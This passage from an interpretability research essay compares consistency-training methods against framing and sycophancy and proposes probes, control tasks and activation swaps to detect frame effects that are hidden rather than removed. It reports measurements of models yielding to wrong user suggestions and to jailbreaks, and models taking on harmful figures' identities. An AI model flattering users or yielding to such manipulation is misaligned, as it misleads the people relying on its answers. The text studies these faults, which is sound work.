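A developer can easily remove the user's opinion from an arithmetic question, but every telling of a dilemma has some emphasis. In Gemma-3-4B, the abstract tellings scored much closer to the condemning ones than to the sympathetic ones. If a developer used the abstract telling as the clean prompt, BCT would teach the model to apply its default severity to every telling. Consistency training can entrench a fault in this way.

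Majority voting avoids having to choose a clean version. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave a model 4 to 15 wordings of the same question. If more than half of the answers agreed, the majority answer became the training target for every wording. Otherwise, they left the question out of training. A second loss pulled wordings with minority or less confident answers towards the majority wordings with the most confident answers. The paper calls this representation alignment, but the loss compares the probabilities of answer tokens, so it constrains outputs, as BCT does.

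On 11 datasets of non-moral language tasks, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's agreement between wordings by 11.6 percentage points and its accuracy (measured by the F1 score) by 8.9 points. But the majority answers were unreliable, scoring only 59.5 out of 100 on F1 before training. Moral dilemmas add a further difficulty, because the majority depends on which tellings the developer includes. With two condemning tellings and one sympathetic one, the condemning verdict would often be the majority simply because more of the tellings favored it.

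Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, dealt with framing directly, and their test set includes 1,156 moral dilemmas. Their method, VALIGN, leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model reads the prompt. It has three parts:

- A system prompt instructs the model to let its core values guide it, however urgent or vivid the description is.
- At one layer, VALIGN adds a vector taken from the model's activations when someone asks it which values it uses to make decisions.
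- At the same layer, VALIGN removes the four directions along which changes in vividness and time horizon moved the activations most.

Across all kinds of framing, VALIGN reduced the share of flipped decisions from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 32.3% to 21.1% in a Qwen model and from 21.9% to 18.2% in a Mistral model. Some of these flips may have been reasonable. One of the paper's examples rewords "a post with harmful ideology" as "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim of harm.

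The paper concludes that VALIGN promotes "genuine representational stability". Its evidence for this is that the distribution of the model's answers became steadier, which a cancelling model would achieve as well. One of its own experiments points towards cancelling. When a scenario's wording stressed short-term or long-term consequences, the untreated Llama model flipped 30.2% of its decisions and the full method cut this to 13.3%. Without the step that removes directions, the figure was 45.6%. The system prompt and the added vector had together made the model more sensitive to this kind of framing, and the removal step was covering it up. This is what the toy table predicts for the cancelling model when we take away its late subtraction. (For frames that emphasised different values, leaving out the removal step made almost no difference.)

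Gautam and colleagues also tested a non-moral influence that builds up over a whole text, as a moral frame does. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model up to 32 biographical facts about a figure such as Stalin or Einstein. Each fact was innocuous, but together they led the model to adopt the figure's identity. Before consistency training, the model took on harmful figures' identities 93% of the time when given all 32 facts. ACT reduced this to 39% and BCT to zero, although both methods used only facts about Hitler in training.

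BCT may therefore work better than ACT against an influence that has no single location. But the BCT model rejected Einstein's identity as completely as Stalin's, and its answers to the study's two moral questions received a perfect safety score for every figure and every number of facts. This looks like a fixed answer, which is fine when someone asks a chatbot its name, but a moral verdict has to change with the facts.

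### Similar answers, different activations

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They replaced the activations at every layer and every prompt token with those from the clean prompt. The share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer rose from 49% to 86%. Patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%.

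Patching every layer comes close to replacing the wrapped prompt with the clean one, so 86% is roughly the most we could expect from perfect matching over the prompt. After training with ACT, the same model reached 64.0%, well short of that. The two methods had similar effects across the five models in the study:

| Share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
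|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The researchers had expected ACT either to fail or to work much better than BCT, and say they were wrong. The two methods did differ on jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT only reduced it to 52.2%.

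The methods seem to have taught the models different things, despite the similar sycophancy scores. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. During BCT, the distance between clean and wrapped activations rose. During ACT, the distance fell, but the BCT loss barely changed.

ACT could improve the model's choices without lowering the BCT loss, possibly because the loss covers every token of the stored answer, while the sycophancy score depends only on which option the model picks. A model can switch to the right option and still word its answer differently from the stored one.

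Another experiment shows that activation training can leave part of the network unchanged. When Irpan and colleagues applied ACT to Gemma 2 2B but updated only the second half of the layers, the model still avoided the suggested answer 60.0% of the time, which preserved about three quarters of the gain from updating all the layers. The first half kept its original weights, so it must have processed the user's suggestion as it did before training. It is unknown whether those layers had already turned the suggestion into a leaning towards the wrong answer.

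### Directions that training adds

Gautam and colleagues repeated the loss comparison on Gemma-3-4B with all four methods. Training with any one of ACT, MLPCT and AttCT also lowered the losses of the other two, while training with BCT mainly lowered its own loss.

They then compared the changes that training made to the activations. For each method, they ran the trained and the untrained model on the same prompts and averaged the difference:

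Δ(method) = average over prompts of [h(trained model) − h(untrained model)]

At layer 13, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's direction had a cosine near zero with all three at that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at the MLP output of layer 28. Ordinary fine-tuning without a consistency loss did not produce the direction that those three methods shared. In a summary of the paper, Gautam and colleagues write that BCT "seems to find a different fix".

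However, BCT barely changed how this model responds to wrong suggestions. A wrong suggestion raised the model's chance of choosing the suggested answer by 52.0 percentage points before BCT and by 52.4 points afterwards. ACT reduced this effect to 0.1 points. On a second test set, BCT only lowered it from 43.6 to 41.8 points. The layer-13 comparison also used only prompts on which the untrained model failed and at least one trained model succeeded, and the BCT model probably failed on most of these. BCT's direction may differ from the others because the BCT model still follows the suggestion.

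Irpan and colleagues had more success with BCT on the same model. They tuned the learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters on 4,000 prompts, apparently using a fixed recipe. We would learn more from comparing directions if we used a BCT model that resists suggestions as well as the ACT model does.

Gautam and colleagues also tested how the learned directions take effect. They added each method's direction to the untrained model and measured how much this changed the score of the correct answer relative to that of the suggested one. When they subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer, nearly all of the effect disappeared for all four methods. We should expect this result from both the ignoring model and the cancelling model, because a layer's output can reach later layers only through the residual stream.

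In the last of these experiments, they copied a single activation from the ACT model into the untrained one. They used only prompts on which the untrained model followed the wrong suggestion and the activation-trained models answered correctly. Copying the residual stream at layer 26 made the untrained model answer correctly on 78% of these prompts. Copying activations from early layers had little effect.

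Layer 26 is about three quarters of the way through a 34-layer network, although the paper calls the intervention mid-layer. At that depth, the last token's activation may already encode the chosen answer. The result shows that one late activation is usually enough to transfer the ACT model's decision, but it doesn't show where training changed how the model reaches that decision. Activations from the BCT model also recovered little, which is unsurprising if that model was still following the suggestion.

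ACT can almost eliminate the effect of a suggestion in the training format but leave sycophancy on other prompts. On a separate set of questions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, Gemma-3-4B agreed with the user 90.4% of the time before ACT and 76.0% afterwards. Agreement between activations on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped responding to the influence in general.

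### Does BCT only suppress?

BCT makes the answers agree while the activations move apart. This could mean that the disagreement is still inside the model and that BCT produces suppressed variation, but these results don't establish that. If it were true, it would be useful, because a developer could then choose between grounded and suppressed agreement by choosing a loss.

The argument fails because the raw distance between activations measures more than a change in leaning. A wrapped prompt is longer than a clean one and has a different style, and the activations may reflect those differences too. We can see how misleading the total distance can be if we split the difference between two activations into a part along the judgment direction and a part covering all the other directions. The numbers below are invented, and the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the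 two parts.

| Invented case | Along the judgment direction | All other directions | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 8 | 10.0 |
| After BCT | 1 | 12 | 12.0 |
| After ACT | 6 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

In this example, BCT increases the distance by a fifth but removes most of the frame's effect on the leaning. ACT reduces the distance by a third but doesn't change the frame's effect on the leaning. Real training could produce either result, and the distances that Irpan and colleagues report are compatible with both.

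A BCT model might also detect the wrapper more strongly than before, because it has to recognise the text it should discount. This would increase the distance whether the model used that signal to block the suggestion early or to subtract its effect late.

At the final layer, the yes-minus-no score is, apart from a rescaling step, the activation measured along the judgment direction. So if BCT brings the scores for two tellings closer together, it must also bring their final activations closer together along that direction. If those activations move farther apart overall, the increase must come from other directions. We still don't know what happens midway through the network.

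Training on outputs does not always make activations less similar across wordings. In the majority-vote study, Hejabi and colleagues used a training loss based only on outputs, and similarity rose on 10 of the 11 datasets. They measured it in the final layer, just before the model began its answer. The model produces its answer from these activations, so they had to become more alike in some respect once the answers agreed, and a cancelling model could show the same rise.

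BCT may still produce suppressed variation, since its loss permits it. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, changing a hint's position revived the hint's influence after some forms of consistency training. But we can't tell from the activation distances whether BCT produced suppressed variation in any particular model.

### Measuring the frame gap along the judgment direction

A better comparison would measure only the part of the activation that favours one verdict over the other. Take the activation h at the last token before the answer and let J be the judgment direction. The model's internal leaning on a given telling at layer L is

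leaning(L) = h(L) · J / |J|

The *frame gap*, G(L), is the absolute difference between the leanings on the sympathetic and condemning tellings of a dilemma, averaged over all dilemmas. The sympathetic telling sometimes backfires, and with signed differences those cases would offset the others and make the gap look too small.

The *dilemma gap*, D(L), shows whether the model still distinguishes between cases. To calculate it, we average the leanings over each dilemma's tellings, then take the average absolute difference between pairs of different dilemmas. Dividing both gaps by their values before training shows how much of each has survived:

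g(L) = G(L) after training / G(L) before training

d(L) = D(L) after training / D(L) before training

If g is small and d is close to 1, training has removed the frame's effect on the leaning while keeping the differences between cases. The ratio g/d corrects for a change in overall scale. If training merely doubled every activation, g and d would both be 2 and the ratio would be 1.

The next table applies this to three invented models, using made-up numbers. After training, all three give the same verdict on both tellings of every dilemma. Before training, the frame gap is 6 at layer 25 and 12 at the final layer, and the dilemma gap is 8 at layer 25 and 10 at the final layer.

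| Invented model | Layer | Frame gap | Dilemma gap | g | d | g/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 25 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Ignoring | Final | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cancelling | 25 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Cancelling | Final | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Constant | 25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Constant | Final | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

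The ignoring and cancelling models look the same at the final layer, but at layer 25 the cancelling model still has 95% of its original frame gap. The constant model has also lost its frame gap, along with nearly all of its ability to distinguish between dilemmas. Its g/d at layer 25 is about the same as the cancelling model's, so researchers should report g and d separately as well as their ratio.

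Parts of this measure already exist. Hwang and colleagues calculated, at each layer, how far a frame moved the score of the model's original choice relative to the alternative. In the models they tested, this shift distinguished cases where the decision flipped from the others mainly in the middle-to-final layers. They used this calculation to diagnose untreated models, and comparing the results before and after training would give something close to g.

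Hejabi and colleagues made a comparison similar to the one between g and d to check that their training had not made all activations alike. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average distance between examples with different correct answers rose from 0.028 to 0.032. The distance between examples with the same correct answer and their group's average fell from 0.022 to 0.018. These distances are measured in the whole activation space, so they don't isolate the verdict.

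The frame gap can also miss effects of the frame. In the untrained Gemma-3-4B, the frame already influenced the final verdict at layer 20, before it showed up along the judgment direction. If the gap was close to zero before training, dividing by it would give a meaningless ratio, so the comparison should use only layers where the original gap clearly exceeds the gap along random directions. Even at those layers, a small g does not rule out a frame effect that acts outside the judgment direction.

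Because the judgment direction depends on the question, researchers would also need to repeat the measurement with the question negated. They should include, for comparison, a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, in case any further training shrinks the gap.

A fair comparison between BCT and ACT would use versions of the model whose answers are equally consistent on tellings that neither method saw in training. Otherwise, a large frame gap in the BCT model might only mean that BCT had failed, as it seems to have in the Gemma model Gautam and colleagues examined. A small gap would be stronger evidence after BCT than after ACT, because ACT directly trains the model to reduce such differences.

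## Probing for the frame and for the model's leaning

The frame gap can miss a frame effect that does not yet lie along the judgment direction, as happens at layer 20 of Gemma-3-4B. A probe can learn a new direction at each layer, so it may find a leaning before the model represents it as an answer. But a probe can also pick up on word choice, length or the story's topic, and a convincing test has to rule these out.

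### Setting up the test

The researcher starts with a few hundred dilemmas and writes each one in several frames. The frames might vary the tone, the narrator and the order of the facts, and human readers would check that the facts stay the same across frames. Each dilemma also needs a version with one fact changed, such as the servant volunteering to hold the door. Writing every frame for both sets of facts keeps the researcher from mistaking a response to the facts for a response to the frame.

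The researcher then runs all the texts through the original model, the consistency-trained model and a copy given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and saves the residual stream at every layer. The best position to probe is the last token before the answer. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) trained probes on activations from differently framed prompts, but took the activations from the last token of the finished response, where a probe may only be detecting what the model has already written.

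At each layer, separate linear probes predict the frame, a consideration such as whether the servant volunteered, and the verdict the model favours. The consideration probe's output need not be a yes or no. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), probes predicted a mix of five moral frameworks at each of four steps in a model's reasoning.

The test set should contain only dilemmas that don't appear in the probes' training data in any version. Otherwise, a probe could identify the servant's story from the word "door" and output the verdict paired with it in training. The test set should also include a type of frame that was absent from training, such as a change of narrator when the training texts varied only the tone. A frame probe that detects changes of tone but not changes of narrator has probably learned emotional vocabulary.

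### What each cause predicts

| After consistency training | Can a probe read the frame? | Can a probe read the considerations? | Does the leaning follow the frame? | Does the leaning follow the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded agreement | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suppressed variation | Yes, before the correction | Usually | Yes, at some layer before the output | Usually |
| Fixed answer | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |

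Reading the frame or the considerations can't tell the three causes apart, because a model may encode either without using it. Suppressed variation is the only one of the three that predicts a leaning which follows the frame inside the network while the verdict stays the same. (If a fixed answer overwrites a frame-dependent evaluation, the leaning would follow both the frame and the facts midway, and neither at the output.)

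### A leaning probe can learn the correction

A leaning probe trained in the obvious way, with the consistency-trained model's own verdicts as labels, can miss the suppressed variation the researcher is looking for.

Suppose that midway through the cancelling model, the activation has two coordinates, the score m + 3f and the frame f. The final verdict depends only on m. A linear probe trained on both frames can compute (m + 3f) − 3f = m, so with m = −1 it outputs −1 for both tellings. We would conclude that the agreement is grounded, but the probe has only learned the subtraction that the model performs later.

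Training the leaning probe on a single frame avoids this. In the abstract tellings, f = 0, so the second coordinate never varies and a probe that penalises unnecessary weights will give it no weight. The probe then reads m + 3f, which gives +2 on the sympathetic tellings and −4 on the condemning ones.

The example also shows that probe accuracy can fail to distinguish an ignoring model from a cancelling one. An ignoring model that stores the frame separately has the activations m and f, while the cancelling model has m + 3f and f. We can compute either pair from the other, so the two models hold the same information, and a probe that can use both coordinates will be equally accurate on each. The models differ in which direction their later layers use as the verdict. Training a probe on one frame gives a reasonable guess at that direction, but only an intervention can confirm it.

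### Controls for the probe

*Decoded but Unused* used 200 sympathetic and condemning tellings, and each activation had 2,560 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Testing on new dilemmas catches most of this memorisation, but not when the probe relies on an irrelevant feature that appears in both the training and test sets.

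Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave every word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the words, so its accuracy shows how much it can achieve without any grammar. Barez and colleagues write the resulting measure as

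selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They also found that probes on one layer of the language model ELMo were no more accurate than probes on random representations, but were much more selective.

Copying this control directly would not work for dilemmas. If each dilemma has its own random label and the test uses new dilemmas, any probe will score about 50% because it cannot predict the new labels. The control labels have to depend on something that recurs across dilemmas, such as the length of the text, the narrator or the opening phrase.

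*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to do this on a non-moral task. Its probes predicted success from a model's hidden states, but some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate and destroyed everything else. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. (The scale is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

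For moral framing, the researcher could sort the tellings into length bands and shuffle the frame labels within each band. If 70% of the long tellings are sympathetic and 70% of the short ones are condemning, length alone predicts the frame with 70% accuracy. A frame probe that scores 75% is then detecting very little beyond length.

A control that stays at chance is evidence only against memorisation. On one toy task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Such a gap shows that the real probes aren't just fitting noise, but a cue that always accompanies the true label would produce the same gap.

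Control tasks also have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy on Hewitt and Liang's control is pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If names or opening phrases are harder to read after consistency training, selectivity will therefore rise even though the frame is no easier to read than before. Researchers should publish accuracy on both the frame and the control task, not just the difference.

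Probing experiments need a separate control for cue words. A classifier that only counts words in the text shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label, and a hand-written list of telltale words is an even stronger baseline.

#### Moving a probe from the original model to the trained one

Framing changes many of the original model's verdicts, so a leaning probe trained on that model can learn a direction along which both the frame and the facts move the answer. The researcher then applies the probe, without retraining it, to the consistency-trained model. If the probe's output still separates the dilemmas but no longer changes with the frame, the frame has stopped affecting the leaning the probe learned to read in the original model. If the output still changes with the frame but the verdict does not, suppression becomes more likely.

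The probe may also fail to tell even an easy "yes" case from an easy "no" case. Training may have moved the leaning to another direction, so this failure would not be evidence of grounded agreement. The researcher would then have to train a new probe on a single frame in the trained model. Applying the old probe to the copy that received ordinary fine-tuning shows how much drift to expect from any further training.

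Accuracy can also be too close to its ceiling to show a change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measures how much random noise the activations can take before a probe fails, which can reveal differences between probes that all score near 100%. The noise has to be scaled to the size of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* that moral probes in one model tolerated about 2.3 times as much noise as those in another, but the ratio fell to about 1.2 once the noise was scaled for each model. Consistency training could also change the size of a model's activations, and an unscaled noise test would then show a difference unrelated to the frame.

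### Rules, consequences and the wording of the question

*Rule vs. Consequence* comes close to the crossed design described above. In it, Eugenie Shi attached two kinds of question to scenarios from three moral benchmarks. One cited a rule, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and asked whether the action was acceptable. The other asked whether the action was acceptable in light of the outcomes for those involved. Half the scenarios were acceptable according to the benchmarks and half were not, which gave four combinations with 180 training examples each. The questions don't change only the frame, because citing a rule can also add a consideration.

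Shi trained one probe for the style of the question and another for the acceptability label. In Qwen2.5-7B, the style probe's direction correlated at 0.90 with style and 0.03 with acceptability. The acceptability probe's direction correlated at 0.86 with acceptability and 0.02 with style. The results were similar in two other models, and both probes scored 100% on new questions from the same templates.

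The style probe did much worse when the wording changed. Shi wrote 32 new questions by hand and compared the probe with classifiers that saw only the text.

| Classifier for question style | Same templates | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 59.4% |
| Hand-written keyword detector | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Single-word frequencies | 100% | 50.0% |
| Word-pair frequencies | 100% | 43.8% |

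An accuracy of 59.4% means 19 correct answers out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The probe beats the better word-frequency classifier by 9.4 points, or three questions. The paper gives this lead as 15.6 points, which is actually the lead over the weaker classifier.

Leaving out one source of scenarios at a time led to a similar failure. The style probe scored between 90% and 100% on three of the four held-out sources, but only 51.7% on the fourth, where both kinds of question open with the same words. The direction it learned without that source still had a cosine of 0.835 with the original direction, so a stable direction does not guarantee that a probe will work on new text.

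The acceptability probe learned the benchmarks' labels rather than the model's verdicts. It matched the labels every time, while Qwen's own answers matched them only 61.3% of the time, and only 18.3% when the action was acceptable and the question was about outcomes. The probe therefore detected something that the model had encoded, or some trace of how the benchmarks were written, but not the verdict that the model was about to give. A leaning probe has to predict the model's own verdicts, including those that differ from the benchmarks' labels.

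Shi also tested whether the directions affect the model's verdicts. Adding the style direction to Qwen's activations moved the score between acceptable and unacceptable by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. Removing both learned directions had almost no selective effect, perhaps because the model stores the same information elsewhere. On neutral prompts, an activation's position along the style direction did not correlate with the style of reasoning the model then used. The direction can influence verdicts, but there is little evidence that it represents a way of reasoning rather than the wording of a question.

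### Moral content, general evaluation and the word "morally"

A probe that appears to detect moral content may instead be detecting the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini separated the two with pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. The moral pairs include comforting versus mocking a crying child. Pairs about prudence include inspecting versus forgetting the tent before a camping trip, and others concern manners, taste or evidence. A further group describes things, such as a good or bad harvest, rather than people's conduct.

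Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and their ratings were used to choose the final set of 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms and 40 descriptive pairs. The two phrases in each pair had the same number of tokens, so they could not be told apart by length. Each phrase was tested with and without "morally" at the end, on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

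The study first looked for moral features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, 91 features seemed to respond to moral prompts but not to neutral ones. The study then swapped the last words of the prompts.

| Average activation of the 91 features | Prompt ends in "morally" | Prompt ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral phrases | 0.150 | 0.007 |
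| Neutral phrases | 0.096 | 0.001 |

In all 14 sets of features that the study examined, the features responded mostly to the last word of a phrase. Descriptive phrases ending in "morally" activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. A probe trained to tell moral prompts ending in "morally" from neutral prompts ending in something else could easily end up detecting the last word too.

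The models encode which kind of norm is at stake. For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten attention heads they had identified as affecting moral answers, and trained a linear classifier on what those heads add to the residual stream. Without the word "morally", it picked the right norm out of five in 83% of cases. But a classifier trained on ten random heads also reached 83%, although the selected heads had four to five times as much effect on the answers. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show which heads matter for the judgment.

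A stricter test used pairs with nearly identical wording that differed only in who was at risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The first is a moral matter and the second mainly a matter of prudence. Classifiers trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time without retraining. This is much better evidence than accuracy on familiar templates, because the classifiers had few differences in wording to rely on. However, there were only 23 such comparisons, and language models, rather than the annotators, had checked them.

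The selected heads did not specialise in morality. When "morally" was present, their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for other norms (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When it was absent, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90, 0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, they also carried as much of the effect for phrases about good or bad events that don't involve anyone's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. The directions that separate good from bad in moral pairs and in other normative pairs were similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94.

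A leaning probe may therefore pick up a general sense of good and bad. Sympathetic tellings often contain more warmth and pity, which could change the probe's reading without any change in how the model judges the act. To check, the researcher could vary how pleasant the events around the act are, for example by setting the servant's story in fine weather or in a storm. If the reading changes with the weather but the original model's verdict does not, the probe is too broad. If the verdict changes too, the model may be judging people through a general sense of good and bad, and the probe has found a real way the frame affects the verdict. The study used short phrases and gave its tuned models no chat format, so the results could differ for longer dilemmas.

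### When the probe is less stable than the model

An unreliable leaning probe could make grounded agreement look like suppressed variation. Suppose the model judges two tellings of a dilemma by the same considerations, but the probe responds partly to vocabulary. The probe's reading will change between tellings while the verdict stays the same, which is the pattern expected from suppression.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on five kinds of moral scenario from the ETHICS benchmark, covering rules, consequences, character, fairness and common sense. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy on character and 84% on consequences. But when the test scenarios were reworded without changing their meaning, each probe's predictions correlated only weakly with its predictions on the originals. Steering the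 model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but did not improve its moral accuracy.

A leaning probe should therefore pass two checks in the original model before we apply it to a trained one. Its reading should barely change after trivial edits, which flipped only 7.5% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. When its reading changes between two frames, the model's verdict score should tend to move in the same direction. Without these checks, if the reading varies in a model with consistent verdicts, we can't tell whether the variation comes from the model or the probe.

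### How moral considerations are laid out

Models don't seem to place every moral consideration on a single good-or-bad direction, nor does each consideration seem to have its own direction that stays the same in every context. This makes considerations probes harder to build.

Xu and colleagues tested each probe on the four kinds of scenario it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on rules reached 67% on character, while one trained on common sense scored 51% on fairness, about the same as guessing. The probes gave confident readings even when they failed, so a confident reading on an unfamiliar kind of dilemma means little. Models also gave more varied answers when the probes for rules and for consequences confidently disagreed, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. Xu and colleagues note that difficult scenarios could cause both the disagreement and the variety.

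Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on small pretrained models, one for each category in moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones. In a model with about a billion parameters, the average cosine between the six probes' directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The moral concepts therefore seem to share something, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether it is morality or just emotional charge.

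The average cosine between six non-moral probes rose to 0.53 when they all used the same pool of neutral sentences, because each direction then included the same contrast with that pool. This is a reason to probe for framing by comparing two matched tellings of the same dilemma, rather than comparing each telling with a shared set of neutral texts.

The study also examined 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for only about 12% of the direction separating these dilemmas from neutral text, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself. But noise could explain part of the unaccounted-for share, because each dilemma direction came from about 16 pairs of texts in a space of 2,048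 dimensions. Either way, a considerations probe trained on simple sentences may miss the same consideration in a dilemma, so it should be trained on dilemmas.

### Consistency without moral distinctions

A model might give the same answer across frames because it barely represents the moral considerations. If it did not distinguish a volunteer from someone who could not refuse, there would be no framing effect to correct, and the model would be consistent for the wrong reason. Its leaning would depend on neither the frame nor the facts, just as if it always gave a fixed answer.

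Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, argue that most current models have this kind of problem. They gave 16,315 short descriptions of actions to 23 open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and compared the activations with human moral ratings. For each moral domain, they averaged the activations for the clearest virtues and for the clearest vices. Most models did not reliably separate the two averages, and the cosine similarity between them was often above 0.5 in the middle layers. The exception was the gpt-oss-120b family, where the overall average cosine for the five domains ranged from −0.38 to −0.03. Pretrained, chat-tuned and safety-tuned versions of the same model gave similar results.

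The models also captured degrees of wrongness poorly. An action's closeness to its category's average never correlated above 0.55 with the human rating of how typical the action was. Linear probes for the full set of ratings did best in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an adjusted R² of 0.26 (1 would be perfect prediction).

These measures can make a model look more indifferent than it is. Two categories can have a high cosine and still be easy to separate. If virtues average (10, 1) and vices average (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, but the second coordinate separates the averages. The large shared coordinate could represent the topic, since helping and hurting a child are both about a child. Li and colleagues subtract the average of all actions before comparing, but this does not remove what actions within one domain have in common.

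The study's adjusted R² also understates how well the probes perform. The adjustment corrects for extra coordinates inflating a probe's fit to its training data, but the study applies it to test data, where there is no such inflation. For example, with 8,000 test examples and 4,096 coordinates, an R² of 0.5 would become −0.02. The penalty grows with the number of coordinates, so it also makes larger models look worse than smaller ones.

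The models' answers don't look indifferent either. All 14 models in Liga and colleagues' study tended to score acceptable scenarios from ETHICS above unacceptable ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B earned the top score on 908 of 1,000 adversarial prompts before they changed anything, and the best result after they adjusted its moral features to fit the human ratings was 953. Their case is stronger on differences of degree. A model could tell kindness from cruelty and still represent a minor slight much like a serious harm, and its consistency on close calls would then deserve little credit. The test should therefore include changes in the severity of a harm as well as changes that reverse the verdict.

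### Probing a model trained for moral consistency

A limited literature search found no study that trains a model for consistency on moral questions and then probes its activations. The nearest match, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself scored. After training, the model's verdicts changed less when the material was reordered. The share of indirect advice in its replies to a set of users' posts also fell, from 25.5% to 6.2%.

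But the trained model accepted the user's framing slightly more often than before training, in 7.5% of posts compared with 5.2%. When a larger model judged the same replies, the rate also rose, by 4.3 percentage points, although the two judges' rates differed widely. The tendency to side with the user on moral questions stayed about the same. Showing the original model four selected examples in the prompt, without training, made it about as consistent under reordering as the trained model, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

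These results come from the models' answers, so they don't show whether the effect of order disappeared inside the network or only at the output. The trained model would be a good subject for the probing test, because order now has little effect on its verdicts while the user's framing still influences its replies. A researcher could first check that the leaning probe detects the effect of framing, which is still visible in the output, and then use the probe to look for any remaining effect of order inside the network.

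## Intervening on activations to find a hidden frame effect

If a model is suppressing a frame effect, removing the part of its computation that corrects for the frame would make its verdict depend on the frame again. A probe can't test this, so we have to change the computation and see whether the verdict changes.

We can try this on the toy cancelling model from the probing section, in the version that keeps a record of the frame, f, beside its score of m + 3f. A late layer reads the record and subtracts 3f from the score. The ignoring model keeps the same record, but its score is m and its late layer doesn't change it. The table again gives the sympathetic telling first.

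| Intervention, with m = −1 | Ignoring model | Cancelling model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 |
| Swap the whole midway activation between tellings | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 |
| Swap only the score | −1 / −1 | −7 / +5 |
| Replace the frame record with its average, 0 | −1 / −1 | +2 / −4 |
| Restore the untrained late layer | −1 / −1 | +2 / −4 |
| Restore the untrained early layer | +2 / −4 | −1 / −1 |

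A model that overwrites a frame-dependent score with a fixed −1 would also return to +2 / −4 if we restored its late layer. Repeating the test with m = +2 distinguishes it from the cancelling model, which responds to the facts even before the restoration. The overwriting model's outputs would go from −1 / −1 to +5 / −1, so the restoration would bring back its response to the facts as well as the frame effect.

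### Swapping activations between tellings

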